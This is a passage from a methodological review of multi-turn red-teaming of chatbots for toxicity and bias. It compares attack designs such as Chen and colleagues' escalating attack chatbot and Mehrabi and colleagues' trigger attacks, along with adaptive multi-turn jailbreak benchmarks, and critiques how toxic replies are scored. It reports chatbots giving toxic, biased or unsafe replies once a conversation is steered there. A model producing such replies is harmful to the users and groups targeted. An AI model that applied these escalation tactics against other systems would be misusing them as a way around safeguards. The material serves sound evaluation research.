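| 4 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

In the full sort, the user's last two messages are toxic. In the split sort, every message in the training data is non-toxic, with a score below 0.5, and every reply is toxic, with a score above 0.5.

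In the test, a prepared opening sentence started each conversation and the attack chatbot wrote the remaining user messages, for five turns in total. Chen and colleagues ran 100 conversations per setting and reported two rates. The toxic-reply rate is the share of conversations in which the target gives at least one toxic reply. The non-toxic-to-toxic rate is the share in which a toxic reply follows a message that was itself non-toxic. The results against DialoGPT-medium were:

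| Order of training sentences | Toxic-reply rate | Non-toxic-to-toxic rate | Average toxicity of user messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 7% | 0.087 |
| Full sort | 42% | 13% | 0.355 |
| Split sort | 37% | 13% | 0.186 |

(Chen and colleagues' text credits both sorts with 42%, but their table gives 37% for the split sort.)

Sorting raised the toxic-reply rate by about 30 points, far too much to be chance. The non-toxic-to-toxic rate rose from 7% to 13%, but that is only six conversations in 100 and could easily be chance. The attack chatbot seems to have learned the two patterns, since the full sort produced the more toxic messages (last column). The split sort did almost as well with messages about half as toxic, so it is more useful for testing whether a chatbot turns toxic without open abuse.

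The opening sentence also affected the toxic-reply rate. Chen and colleagues started 500 conversations with comments from Reddit and collected 205 sentences that had led to toxic replies from DialoGPT-medium. In a separate experiment, they trained the attack chatbot on unsorted comments and changed only the openers. Replacing openers from RealToxicityPrompts with the 205 selected sentences raised the toxic-reply rate from 10% to 36% and the non-toxic-to-toxic rate from 5% to 14%.

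Better openers therefore helped about as much as sorting did. The effect of sorting is also harder to judge, because random order gave a toxic-reply rate of only 10% in the sorting experiment, against 36% in the opener experiment, even though Chen and colleagues report using the selected openers in the sorting experiment too. The two experiments used different collections of training comments, which may account for the gap. If so, sorting may add much less with other training comments.

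### Transfer to other chatbots

DialoGPT-medium was a convenient target because the attack chatbot started as a copy of it and the selected openers had already worked against it. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on three other models and compared it with messages from existing datasets. Each cell in the table gives the toxic-reply rate, followed by the non-toxic-to-toxic rate.

| Source of the user's messages | BlenderBot-large | BlenderBot-small | DialoGPT-large |
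|---|---|---|---|
| Attack chatbot, full sort, selected openers | 34% / 10% | 67% / 11% | 65% / 12% |
| Attack chatbot, full sort, RealToxicityPrompts openers | 33% / 8% | 60% / 9% | 41% / 12% |
| Attack chatbot trained only on non-toxic sentences | 1% / 0% | 9% / 1% | 5% / 2% |
| Offensive messages by crowdworkers | 24% / 4% | 76% / 10% | 3% / 6% |
| Messages from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 10% / 7% | 15% / 4% | 17% / 12% |
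| Messages from inoffensive multi-turn chats | 2% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The attack transferred. The attack chatbot drew a toxic reply in a third to two-thirds of conversations, while inoffensive messages almost never did. The selected openers transferred less evenly. They added 24 points against DialoGPT-large, a larger version of the model Chen and colleagues used to select them, but only seven against BlenderBot-small and one against BlenderBot-large. Openers that work on one chatbot may do so largely because of weaknesses specific to that chatbot.

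In the row for training on non-toxic sentences, the sentences were also in rising order of toxicity, but all scored below 0.5. The resulting attacker was almost harmless, with messages that averaged about 0.07 for toxicity, compared with 0.35 to 0.40 for the fully sorted version. Rising order alone evidently wasn't enough. The attacker also needed toxic sentences in its training data, which made its own messages much more toxic.

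Chen and colleagues describe their attack as better than all of the existing datasets, but in the table one dataset did better against BlenderBot-small. Offensive messages that crowdworkers wrote for Dinan and colleagues' earlier project got a toxic reply in 76% of conversations, compared with 67% for the attack chatbot. Those messages were also more toxic, with an average score of 0.563 compared with 0.470 for the chatbot's messages. Against DialoGPT-large, the messages from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue matched the attack chatbot's non-toxic-to-toxic rate of 12%, although their average toxicity was less than half as high. The attack chatbot's advantage is therefore mainly in the toxic-reply rate.

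For the crowdworkers' offensive messages, the non-toxic-to-toxic rate against DialoGPT-large is 6% and the toxic-reply rate is 3%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because every conversation that counts toward the first rate also counts toward the second, so the first can't be higher.

### What the 67% counts

Chen and colleagues' abstract gives 67% as the best result. This is the toxic-reply rate for BlenderBot-small, which measures how often the attacker can get at least one toxic reply in five turns by any means, including open abuse. The non-toxic-to-toxic rate for the same conversations, which measures only how often the chatbot gives a toxic reply to a non-toxic message, is 11%.

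The difference between the two rates is the share of conversations in which every toxic reply came after a toxic message. This was the case in 56 of the 67 successful conversations for BlenderBot-small, 53 of 65 for DialoGPT-large, and 24 of 34 for BlenderBot-large. Most of the attack's successes were therefore conversations in which the chatbot was toxic only in response to toxic messages. This still matters to developers, since a customer-service bot shouldn't insult even rude customers. But a filter on users' messages could do much more to prevent this than to stop a chatbot from starting the abuse.

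The 11% is also easy to overinterpret, because only the message immediately before the toxic reply has to be non-toxic. An earlier message may have been openly abusive, and the chatbot may already have given a toxic reply to it. To find out how often a chatbot turns toxic without any toxic user messages, a tester would have to count only conversations in which all five messages score below the threshold. That number can't be higher than 11%, and it may be much lower.

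Both rates also measure whether the chatbot fails at least once in five replies. If each reply carried the same independent risk, a toxic-reply rate of 67% would correspond to a risk of about 20% per reply, and a non-toxic-to-toxic rate of 11% to a little over 2%. The real risk was probably lower in the early turns and higher in the later ones, because the attack chatbot's messages tended to become more toxic.

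### Comparing the two designs

Mehrabi and colleagues report a success rate of about 20% for the one reply that follows the attack. Chen and colleagues report 42% over five replies against DialoGPT-medium, and up to 67% against other models. On the same equal-risk assumption, 42% over five replies is about 10% per reply. A single toxic message that suited the conversation may therefore have been at least as effective per reply as five escalating ones. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different sizes of DialoGPT, and the 20% comes from human raters while the 42% comes from Perspective.

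The designs also need different kinds of access. The trigger search uses the parameters of a language model. Mehrabi and colleagues had DialoGPT write both the attacks and the replies, which was easy with a small open model. Chen and colleagues' attacker only needs to send messages and read replies, so a tester could use it on a chatbot behind a commercial interface.

Neither attacker changes its approach when an attempt fails. Mehrabi and colleagues' program chooses the attack turn by the toxicity of the message, before the target has replied. Chen and colleagues' attack chatbot gets the target's replies as part of the history, but it gets no signal about whether they were toxic. Chen and colleagues list this lack of feedback as a limitation.

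Newer attackers often do use feedback. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, distinguishes tests that judge only the final reply from adaptive attacks, in which a score for each reply helps determine the next message. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) provides a measure of how much this can matter. It tested GPT-4.1-mini in four-turn medical conversations with three kinds of attacker and reported the share of unsafe replies at the last turn:

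| How the attacker writes its messages | Unsafe replies at turn four |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 58.6% |
| A fixed sequence of tactics, with wording that adapts to the conversation | 59.7% |
| Live choice of both tactics and wording | 78.8% |

Adapting the wording made almost no difference, while choosing the tactic live added 19 points. Most of that gain had appeared by the second turn, when the live attacker reached 77.7%. Chen and colleagues' attack chatbot resembles the middle row, since it adapts its wording to the conversation but always follows the same escalation plan. An attacker that could drop the plan when it wasn't working might have done considerably better. These figures are for unsafe medical replies, not toxic ones. However, the live attack's highest rate in any category was 89.0%, for discrimination, which is closer to toxicity.

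As with any simulated user, though, feedback makes models harder to compare, because each target gets different messages.

### Where to put the attack

Mehrabi and colleagues attacked in the third of ten turns. The remaining seven turns show whether the chatbot returns to normal after one toxic reply or stays toxic for the rest of the conversation, which is worse for the user. Inserting the attack in the final turn can't show which would happen, because the conversation ends with the first reply to the attack.

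A chatbot that has given one toxic reply may give more, since that reply stays in the dialogue history. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one language model try to provoke a chatbot based on DeepMind's Gopher, in conversations of up to eight messages per side. They generated 4,000 conversations for each of several ways of instructing the attacker. The more consecutive offensive replies the chatbot had already given, the more likely its next reply was to be offensive.

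This pattern would appear if toxic replies led to more toxic replies, but it could also appear because some conversations have a more effective attacker or a more inflammatory subject from the start. Those conversations will tend to have offensive replies both early and late, even if the early ones don't influence the late ones. The attacker also kept provoking the chatbot throughout, so the results don't show whether it would have recovered if the attacker had stopped.

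*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) examines harmful replies in general and reports that the share of safe replies began to fall around the third or fourth message, then declined more slowly. One explanation it offers is that earlier unsafe replies stay in the history and make further ones more likely, even when the user's later messages are milder.

A chatbot can recover after an unsafe reply, however. *TAF-MED* (2026) reports 4,000 three-turn conversations in which a user asks for medical guidance and says they intend to treat themselves. The second reply was unsafe in 2,521 of these, and in 495 of those, or about 20%, the third reply was safe again. The rest didn't all stay unsafe, because some received the study's intermediate label. Toxic replies may follow a different pattern from unsafe medical advice, but the result shows that a tester shouldn't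 assume a chatbot that fails once will keep failing.

A direct test of persistence would put the attack in the middle and follow it with harmless messages. It would also need a second version of the conversation with a harmless message in place of the attack. If the attack is in turn k, its effect m turns later is

P(tox(r_(k+m)) ≥ 0.5 | attack in turn k) − P(tox(r_(k+m)) ≥ 0.5 | harmless message in turn k)

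For m = 0, the difference is the immediate effect of the attack. If it shrinks to zero as m grows, the chatbot recovers. The later user messages have to be the same in both versions, because further provocation in only the first version would make the effect look more lasting than it is. These messages should also make sense after either a toxic or a harmless reply.

Putting the attack at the end is better for measuring how the earlier turns affect the reply. An attack in the third turn can also be compared with the same attack sent without any history, but only two turns come before it, so a small effect there is weak evidence about longer conversations. An escalating series is harder to interpret because the fifth reply follows four earlier attack turns and the chatbot's replies to them. If the fifth reply is toxic, the cause might be the last message, the gradual escalation, or a single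 earlier exchange that went badly.

According to *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), a potentially unsafe message may trigger a refusal if it comes too early in a jailbreak but succeed once the conversation has built up enough context. Sending one message after stored histories of different lengths, as suggested earlier, would test whether this also holds for toxicity. Mehrabi and colleagues' method writes a new message from whatever history it receives, so the tester would have to generate the message once and reuse it at every position. Otherwise, differences between positions could come from the wording.

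## Scoring the replies

To summarize a few hundred replies from a test run as one percentage, the tester chooses an instrument to rate each reply, a threshold above which a reply counts as toxic, and a unit to count (replies or whole conversations). Changing any of these can move the percentage as much as changing the attack does. The percentage also needs some measure of its uncertainty.

### Toxicity classifiers

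Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered Perspective API for free since 2017, and it became the standard tool for scoring toxicity. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models.

A Perspective score of 0.7 looks like a 70% chance that the text is toxic, but that reading is usually wrong. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, and in most chatbot tests the share is far lower. Suppose the scores were exactly right for the half-and-half collection, and only 5% of a chatbot's replies are toxic. The odds that a reply scoring 0.7 is toxic are then

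(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.12

which is a probability of about 11%. For a reply scoring 0.9 it is about 32%. When toxic replies are rare, many of the replies just above the threshold will be harmless.

Researchers choose the threshold mostly out of habit. In Chen and colleagues' five-message conversation, the DialoGPT reply scored 0.666, which was toxic by their threshold of 0.5 but wouldn't have been by the 0.7 that other studies have used. Hartmann and colleagues report that many papers don't state their threshold.

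Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation doesn't mention. This hardly matters for DialoGPT, which writes a sentence or two. But current chatbots often write several paragraphs, and Perspective wouldn't score an insult after the first 80 words or so unless the tester split the reply into pieces.

Other classifiers can give quite different results for the same replies. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi and colleagues scored the replies with Perspective, Toxic-bert and the safety classifier from Xu and colleagues' work on adversarial dialogue. Toxic-bert was the least sensitive of the three and the safety classifier was the most sensitive. The ranking of the attacks also depended on the classifier. The gibberish trigger ranked first with the safety classifier, while two of the newer attacks, the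 trigger with the language-model term and the most toxic message written from the conversation history, did better with Perspective and Toxic-bert.

An attacker that uses a classifier to choose its messages might only be exploiting that classifier's quirks. To check this, Mehrabi and colleagues let the attacker use Toxic-bert alone and scored the replies with the other two classifiers. The attack did about as well as when the attacker used all three, which suggests that the replies really were toxic.

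The agreement with Perspective is weaker evidence than it looks. Toxic-bert belongs to Detoxify, a family of open-source classifiers trained, according to Hartmann and colleagues, on data from three public competitions run by Jigsaw. Detoxify and Perspective therefore share a definition of toxicity and probably make some of the same mistakes. The agreement with human raters is more reassuring. They found about 20% of the replies toxic, which was close to Perspective's figure, although the raters and Perspective could have flagged different replies.

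### Replies that are toxic only in context

Suppose one user asks whether all of [club]'s home matches have sold out, and the chatbot replies, "Yes, all of them." Another user asks whether [club]'s supporters are all idiots and gets the same reply. The second reply is an insult, but Perspective receives only the reply, so it gives both the same low score.

Sending the question along with the answer doesn't solve the problem. The second question contains an insult, so the pair would probably score high even if the chatbot had replied that the supporters are nice people. The tester needs a detector that scores only the last message, using the earlier ones as context. Dinan and colleagues' detector, which did better when it could use the surrounding dialogue, was an early step toward this.

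This weakness is especially serious for late-turn tests because, in many of them, the earlier turns establish who "they" are, and the final reply can be toxic just by expressing agreement. A classifier that scores only the final reply will miss these cases and underestimate the effect of the conversation history.

The classifier can also overestimate the effect of the conversation history. In Jigsaw's own early evaluations, harmless sentences, such as a man saying he is gay, scored as toxic merely because they mentioned an identity. Jigsaw published this failure and ran a competition to address it, but Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies that still found too many flags on LGBTQIA+ content and African-American English. If the earlier turns of a test steer the conversation towards a social group, the final replies will mention that group more often than replies to the same prompt sent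 alone, and some will get high toxicity scores for that reason. Part of the measured effect of the history would then be classifier error.

Classifiers that rely on surface wording also have trouble with replies that disagree with the user. A chatbot that answers "It's unfair to call them idiots" repeats the insult while rejecting it. Hartmann and colleagues list counterspeech (replies that argue against hateful remarks) among the things Perspective has wrongly labelled as hateful. A model that argues with a hostile user could therefore score worse than one that changes the subject.

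A tester can roughly estimate the size of these errors by reading a random sample of flagged and unflagged replies in their full conversations. Reading only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but not the toxic replies that the classifier missed. Tests in several languages need a separate sample for each language, because one study found that Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

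### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw will run Perspective until 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It was also due to stop accepting new access requests in February 2026, so in October 2026 researchers who already have access should still be able to score replies with Perspective, but new users can't.

After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat Chen and colleagues' or Si and colleagues' measurements with the original tool. This was already hard because Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without giving users version numbers or a list of changes, so a score from 2022 and one from 2025 may come from different versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only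 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The rescoring also changed the order of 37 models in a well-known toxicity ranking.

A drop of that size could easily look like progress in chatbot safety. If someone had run the same test on an old model in 2021 and a new one in 2024, much of the apparent improvement might have come from changes to the classifier. The safe procedure is to score both models' replies at the same time with the same version of it, which requires the old replies and not just the old toxicity rate.

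Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 datasets. The archive contains scores and record identifiers but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets. It can't score new replies, but it could help researchers choose a replacement for Perspective. They could run another classifier on the same texts and set its threshold so that it flags the same share as Perspective did. Its rates would then be roughly comparable with Perspective's, although the two classifiers might still flag different texts, and a threshold that suits social-media comments might not suit chatbot replies.

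The obvious replacements for Perspective all have drawbacks. Detoxify is open source, so researchers can keep a fixed version, but it covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and counts profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its standard model name always refers to the latest model, so the model could change between two runs of a test, as Perspective did. For new projects, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or classifiers with public weights and clearly marked versions.

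Another reason to avoid relying on one classifier is that some developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from their training data, and researchers then used it to evaluate the resulting models. If Perspective misses a certain kind of insult, those insults stay in the training data, and the evaluation misses them again when the model repeats them.

### Guard models and LLM judges

A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma, is a language model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe according to a written policy. An LLM judge does a similar job, but it is usually a general-purpose model given instructions and a question. Both can read the whole conversation, so they can in principle recognise "Yes, all of them" as an insult.

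Both also let the tester choose the definition of a failure, so two studies that use the same model may measure different things. Fan and colleagues gave GPT-4 the full conversation and the biased claim it was based on. They told GPT-4 to mark the final reply as biased if it was derogatory or agreed with the claim, but to accept replies that mentioned the claim only to call it wrong. GPT-4 had to answer either "biased" or "not biased". Judging one conversation cost about 1.7 US cents, or roughly $170 for one target model on the full benchmark.

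To check GPT-4's judgments, three students labelled a sample of the same final replies. The table shows the agreement between their labels and GPT-4's for the whole sample and for three of the six tasks. Recall is the share of replies the students considered biased that GPT-4 also flagged. Precision is the share of GPT-4's flags that the students agreed with.

| Task | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
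|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 95.7% | 96.5% | 91.6% |
| Negative Feedback | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Interference from Misinformation | 92.4% | 96.6% | 86.2% |
| Jailbreak Tips | 90.2% | 100% | 40.0% |

The overall figures are good, but GPT-4 flagged far too many replies as biased on Jailbreak Tips. Its accuracy there was 90.2% and it missed no biased replies, so it wrongly flagged the other 9.8%. Since those errors made up 60% of its flags, it must have flagged about 16% of the replies, two and a half times the 6.5% that the students considered biased. Its accuracy was still high because most replies were harmless and easy to label.

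Fan and colleagues found a pattern in most of the disagreements between the students and GPT-4. The students tended to accept a reply that linked a group to a stereotype if it explained the link through outside circumstances or added a balanced-sounding explanation, while GPT-4 marked any such link as biased. More careful labelling wouldn't settle this, because the students and GPT-4 were applying different standards. By the students' standard, the benchmark's Jailbreak Tips rates are much too high. Fan and colleagues also ran Llama Guard 3, which is cheaper than GPT-4. It gave similar overall trends but was less sensitive to implicit bias.

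Newer judges disagree as well. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored the final replies from many multi-turn and single-turn jailbreak attempts with three instruments: a guard model called Qwen3Guard, an LLM judge, and a classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark. For one method tested on GPT-4.1-mini, the guard model counted 88.1% of the attempts as successes, while the other two counted 35.0% and 36.7%. In an extreme case with a small target model, the three rates were 58.8%, 1.7% and 0.0%. These attempts sought harmful help rather than insults, and we can't tell from the figures which instrument was right, but the gaps are large enough that a success rate means little unless the judge is named.

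An LLM judge may score the same reply differently the second time. Feng and colleagues took replies that a judge had accepted as successes during an attack and sent them to the same judge again, with the same instructions and settings. One judge gave the same verdict 82.8% of the time and another 92.0%. The first judge's reversals were mostly large. It scored replies from 0 to 100 and accepted scores of 80 or more, but in 71.0% of the reversals the second score was 0.

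Feng and colleagues rechecked only the successes, so the results don't show how often a rejected reply would pass if it were scored again. The successes were also an unusual sample, because each attack stopped as soon as the judge accepted a reply. If the judge sometimes accepts a reply by mistake, the attack will stop there and count the mistake as a success. When an attack uses a judge to decide when to stop, the final reply therefore needs to be scored again separately, preferably by a different judge.

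### Human raters

Human raters usually provide the standard against which testers check the automatic instruments, but they disagree too. In Mehrabi and colleagues' study, three people rated each conversation, and the agreement on whether the reply was toxic was 0.53 for two of the attacks and 0.58 for the third. These are values of Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the share of pairs of raters who agreed and P_e is the share expected to agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

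About 20% of the ratings were "toxic". Two raters who each gave that answer at random 20% of the time would agree in 68% of cases (0.2² + 0.8²). A kappa of 0.53 therefore corresponds to agreement in about 85% of cases (0.68 + 0.53 × 0.32). Even at that rate, the three raters' vote was split in between a fifth and a quarter of the conversations.

The rule for combining the votes therefore has a large effect on the reported rate. With these figures, a study that required all three raters to call the reply toxic would report toxic replies in 5% to 12% of conversations, while a study that required at least one rater to do so would report them in 28% to 35%. The exact values depend on how many of the split votes went each way.

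Some disagreement is systematic. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that raters' backgrounds and beliefs affect what they label as toxic in borderline cases. A majority vote can hide this disagreement completely. Suppose a reply insults a group that makes up 10% of the raters, and only members of that group recognise the insult. If the tester picks three raters at random, fewer than 3% of panels will have a majority from that group, so the reply will almost always count as harmless. Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to publish the disagreement, broken down by who the raters are and whom the text is about, instead of removing it by averaging.

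This also limits how far a human check can validate an LLM judge. High agreement with three students shows that the judge applies the tester's written rules much as those students do, but people from the groups mentioned in the replies might still score them differently.

### Final reply or any reply

Once every reply has a label, the tester has to decide what to count. If 20 of 100 five-turn conversations contain exactly one toxic reply and the other 80 contain none, then 4% of the 500 replies are toxic, but 20% of the conversations contain a toxic reply. The share of conversations that end in a toxic reply could be anything from 0% to 20%, depending on where the toxic replies came.

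Final-reply scoring suits comparisons with the no-history control. Any-reply scoring is better for measuring what users are exposed to, because it counts an insult in turn three even if the chatbot is polite again by turn five.

Feng and colleagues report both counts, again for harmful requests. The table shows two methods tested on GPT-4.1-mini and scored by the same judge.

| How the method decides when to stop | Final reply successful | Any of the first ten replies successful |
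|---|---|---|
| Stops when its own judge reports a success | 35.0% | 36.9% |
| Always continues to the turn limit | 22.3% | 69.4% |

The ranking of methods can reverse depending on which replies are scored. The method that stops early looks better when only the final reply is scored, but much worse when a toxic reply anywhere in the conversation counts.

Feng and colleagues also took the conversations in which a judge had counted at least one reply as a success, and calculated the share whose final reply the same judge didn't count as one. For one method with a fixed series of messages, this share ranged from 10.9% to 30.8%, depending on the set of requests and the judge. For another that also continued to the end of its plan, it ranged from 26.5% to 37.5%. The share was lower for methods that stopped at the first apparent success, usually between 4% and 13%.

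Some of these conversations probably contained a toxic reply followed by a recovery. Others may have contained no toxic reply, only an earlier one that the judge wrongly marked as toxic. Counting a conversation as a failure if any reply is marked toxic gives the judge more chances to make this mistake.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent. Any-reply scoring will then flag 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵) of harmless five-turn conversations and 18.3% of harmless ten-turn ones. The five-turn figure is the same as in the earlier example of a model with a 2% risk per reply. Final-reply scoring will flag 2% of harmless conversations, however long they are.

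The errors are unlikely to be independent. If a classifier scores text as more toxic when it names a religious group, it may flag every reply in a conversation about that group and none in a conversation about cooking. If an error on one reply always meant an error on every reply in that conversation, the classifier would flag only 2% of clean conversations. The true figure will usually lie between 2% and 9.6%, and a tester can estimate it by running the classifier on conversations that people have judged harmless.

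A tester who needs both counts can report them separately, since they come from the same scored replies. Reporting the toxicity rate at each turn also helps, because it shows whether a high any-reply rate comes from one high-risk turn or from small risks throughout the conversation.

### From a count to a rate

Chen and colleagues measured a non-toxic-to-toxic rate of 12% against DialoGPT-large, or 12 conversations in 100. Another 100 conversations would probably have given a somewhat different rate, and a 95% confidence interval shows roughly how different. Over many repeated studies, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

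For small samples and low rates, Wilson's formula is a good choice:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of conversations, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.12 and n = 100, the interval runs from 7.0% to 19.8%. Narrowing it to about three percentage points on either side would take around 450 conversations.

The formula is also useful when a test finds no toxic replies. If none of 100 conversations contains one, the interval runs from 0% to 3.7%, which doesn't rule out a failure rate of one in 30 conversations. The simpler formula taught in many introductory courses would wrongly give an interval from 0% to 0%.

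Many studies compare results without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks for language models, of which only 16% used either.

The Wilson interval assumes that the conversations are independent, so it will be too narrow if many of them come from the same template. It also ignores classifier errors. With 10,000 conversations, an observed rate of 12% would have an interval of about 11.4% to 12.6%. But if a conversation counts as toxic when any reply is flagged, and the classifier wrongly flags 9.6% of clean conversations, the true rate would be under 3%, provided that the classifier never missed a toxic reply. Running more conversations wouldn't correct that error.

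### What to report

When Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed studies of attacks, they recorded the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts allowed alongside each result. If a study left these out, they kept only a narrower claim without the number. A late-turn toxicity test needs a slightly longer list:

- **Turns:** the number of turns and the position of the attack. The report should also say whether a turn means one message or a message with its reply .
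- **Tries:** the number of times the tester ran each conversation, and whether the rate is an average over the runs or counts a success in any of them.
- **Judge:** the name and version of the instrument, what it could read (the reply alone or the whole conversation), and the date of scoring if it is an online service. For an LLM judge, this includes the full instructions. For human raters, it includes who they were and how the tester combined their votes.
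- **Threshold:** the score at which a reply counts as toxic, and whether the tester chose it before seeing the results.
- **Unit:** the final reply, any reply, or the share of all replies.
- **Sampling settings:** the settings that control randomness and the maximum length of a reply, for both the target and the judge.

Fan and colleagues ran their target models at a temperature of 0.7, which normally makes replies vary from run to run, but they also set k to 1. If k has its usual meaning, the model could choose only the most likely token at each step, so the temperature had no effect. They limited replies to 150 tokens, which could cut off an insult or disclaimer that came late in the reply. Their judge ran at a temperature of 0.6, so its verdicts could vary even for identical replies.

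A report can give most of these details in a sentence or two. For example, it could say that the tester ran 100 five-turn conversations once each at temperature 0.7, with the attack in the fifth turn. It could then name the classifier and its version, say that it read only the final reply, and report that 12 of the replies (95% interval 7% to 20%) scored at least 0.5.

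## The same prompt with and without the earlier turns

The usual argument for multi-turn tests is that single-turn tests miss toxic replies. This could mean that earlier turns make a model more likely to give a toxic reply to the same final message, or only that testers find more toxic replies when they run whole conversations. Testers would find more even if the earlier turns had no effect, because a five-turn conversation gives the model five chances to give one.

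### Final messages sent alone

Fan and colleagues took the last message of each conversation in their benchmark and sent it to the same six models without the four earlier turns. In both versions they scored only the reply to that message, so the number of chances doesn't affect the comparison. The table shows the share of biased replies on the toxicity conversations, averaged over the six tasks.

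| Target model | Last message alone | Last message with its history |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 4.4% | 17.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.9% | 12.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 16.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 18.0% | 17.9% |

The earlier turns raised the rate of biased replies by 8 to 16 points for five of the models and did not change Gemma's average. Most tasks have about 480 toxicity conversations, so increases this large are unlikely to come from random variation in the replies. However, the judge also counted polite agreement with a hateful claim as biased, so "biased" is broader than "toxic".

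Fan and colleagues write that Gemma's rate fell when they added the history, but this seems true only of the stereotype conversations, where it fell from about 26% to 11%. The two labels in the detailed table in their appendix appear to be swapped. The figures under "stereotype" mostly match the toxicity results elsewhere in the paper, and one figure under "toxicity" would imply a rate of −72%. The averages above are calculated as if the labels were swapped.

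The effect of the history also varied a great deal between tasks. These are averages over the six models, again for the toxicity conversations:

| Task | Last message alone | Last message with its history |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered Questions | 0.0% | 12.7% |
| Anaphora Ellipsis | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Jailbreak Tips | 9.1% | 19.0% |
| Interference from Misinformation | 4.1% | 20.2% |
| Negative Feedback | 0.8% | 9.6% |
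| Fixed Format | 23.5% | 2.7% |

(For Anaphora Ellipsis and Jailbreak Tips, the appendix lists larger changes, which would put the rates with history at about 42% and 35%.)

Anaphora Ellipsis has the largest increase but one of the weakest controls. Like Scattered Questions, it ends with a question about an unnamed "them", which probably explains why the rates for both tasks are almost zero without the history. Excluding these two tasks reduces the average increase for the five models other than Gemma from about 12 points to about 8.

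The increase on Jailbreak Tips is also uncertain, because on that task GPT-4 flagged far more replies than the human raters did. On Interference from Misinformation, the results differed widely from the average for some models. The rate rose from 3.7% to 47.4% for ChatGPT and from 2.9% to 55.9% for Mistral, but by less than one percentage point for either version of Llama 2, and it fell from 17.9% to 1.3% for Gemma.

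Negative Feedback provides the best evidence that single-turn tests can miss bias. Its last message names both the group and the trait, so it makes sense without the earlier turns. Llama 3.1 gave no biased replies to that message alone, but 25% of its replies were biased after four turns in which the user had made the same request and disputed the answers. ChatGPT's rate, however, fell from 2.9% to 0.8% when the earlier turns were included.

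Fixed Format shows that a single-turn test can also make a model look much worse than it is in conversation. Gemma gave a biased reply to 86% of the final questions when they came alone, but to only about 6% when they followed harmless questions about the same group in the same layout. Mistral's rate fell from 34% to 6%. Fan and colleagues had expected the opposite when they designed the task, because they thought the model would get used to the layout and keep filling it in when the question became biased.

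They also measured the rate of biased replies at each turn. It generally rose during the conversation and jumped at the last turn, which they interpret as bias building up. However, the last message is usually also the most pointed, so its wording could explain the jump instead of its position. The no-history control is better evidence because it keeps the wording the same.

Scattered Questions did not show this jump. Its rate of toxic replies peaked at the third turn, when the user asks whether the people the model has been speculating about resemble [group]. Later messages linked the group to the trait more openly, and the models started to refuse. The 12.7% figure counts only the final reply, so it understates how often these conversations produced a toxic reply.

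### The 205 opening sentences

Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim about what single-turn tests miss. They had collected 205 sentences as openers for their attack. When they sent these to DialoGPT-medium as single prompts, only 37 got a toxic reply. The other 168 are the basis for the statement in their abstract that existing tools classify 82% of the effective sentences as safe.

Comparing the 18% for single prompts with the 100% for conversations exaggerates the effect of the earlier turns, because the collection included only sentences from conversations that had already turned toxic. DialoGPT's replies are partly random, so many of those conversations would have gone differently on a second attempt. When Chen and colleagues started new conversations with sentences from the same collection, between 10% and 42% contained a toxic reply, depending on how they had trained the attack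 chatbot. The 18% should be compared with that range.

The number of chances matters too. Suppose that the history has no effect at all and that every message has a 10% risk of drawing a toxic reply. The share of five-turn conversations with at least one toxic reply would then be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

In 500 conversations, that comes to 205, the same number of sentences that Chen and colleagues collected from their 500. If a tester then sent the 205 sentences as single prompts, only about 20 would get a toxic reply, and the single-turn test would appear to miss 90% of them. A figure like 82% can therefore arise even if the history has no effect. The actual count of 37 is higher than 20, perhaps because some of the sentences were more provocative than the average message.

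Later messages also contributed to the result, since a conversation counted if any of the four messages after the opener drew a toxic reply. In some conversations, the opener may have had nothing to do with that reply. A better test would have sent each of the five user messages on its own, as many times as it appeared across the conversations.

The pilot study tested its messages separately, but a message with a 10% risk of eliciting a toxic reply will pass a single test 90% of the time. Five such messages that have each passed once can still produce a toxic reply in about 41% of conversations, even if the earlier turns have no effect.

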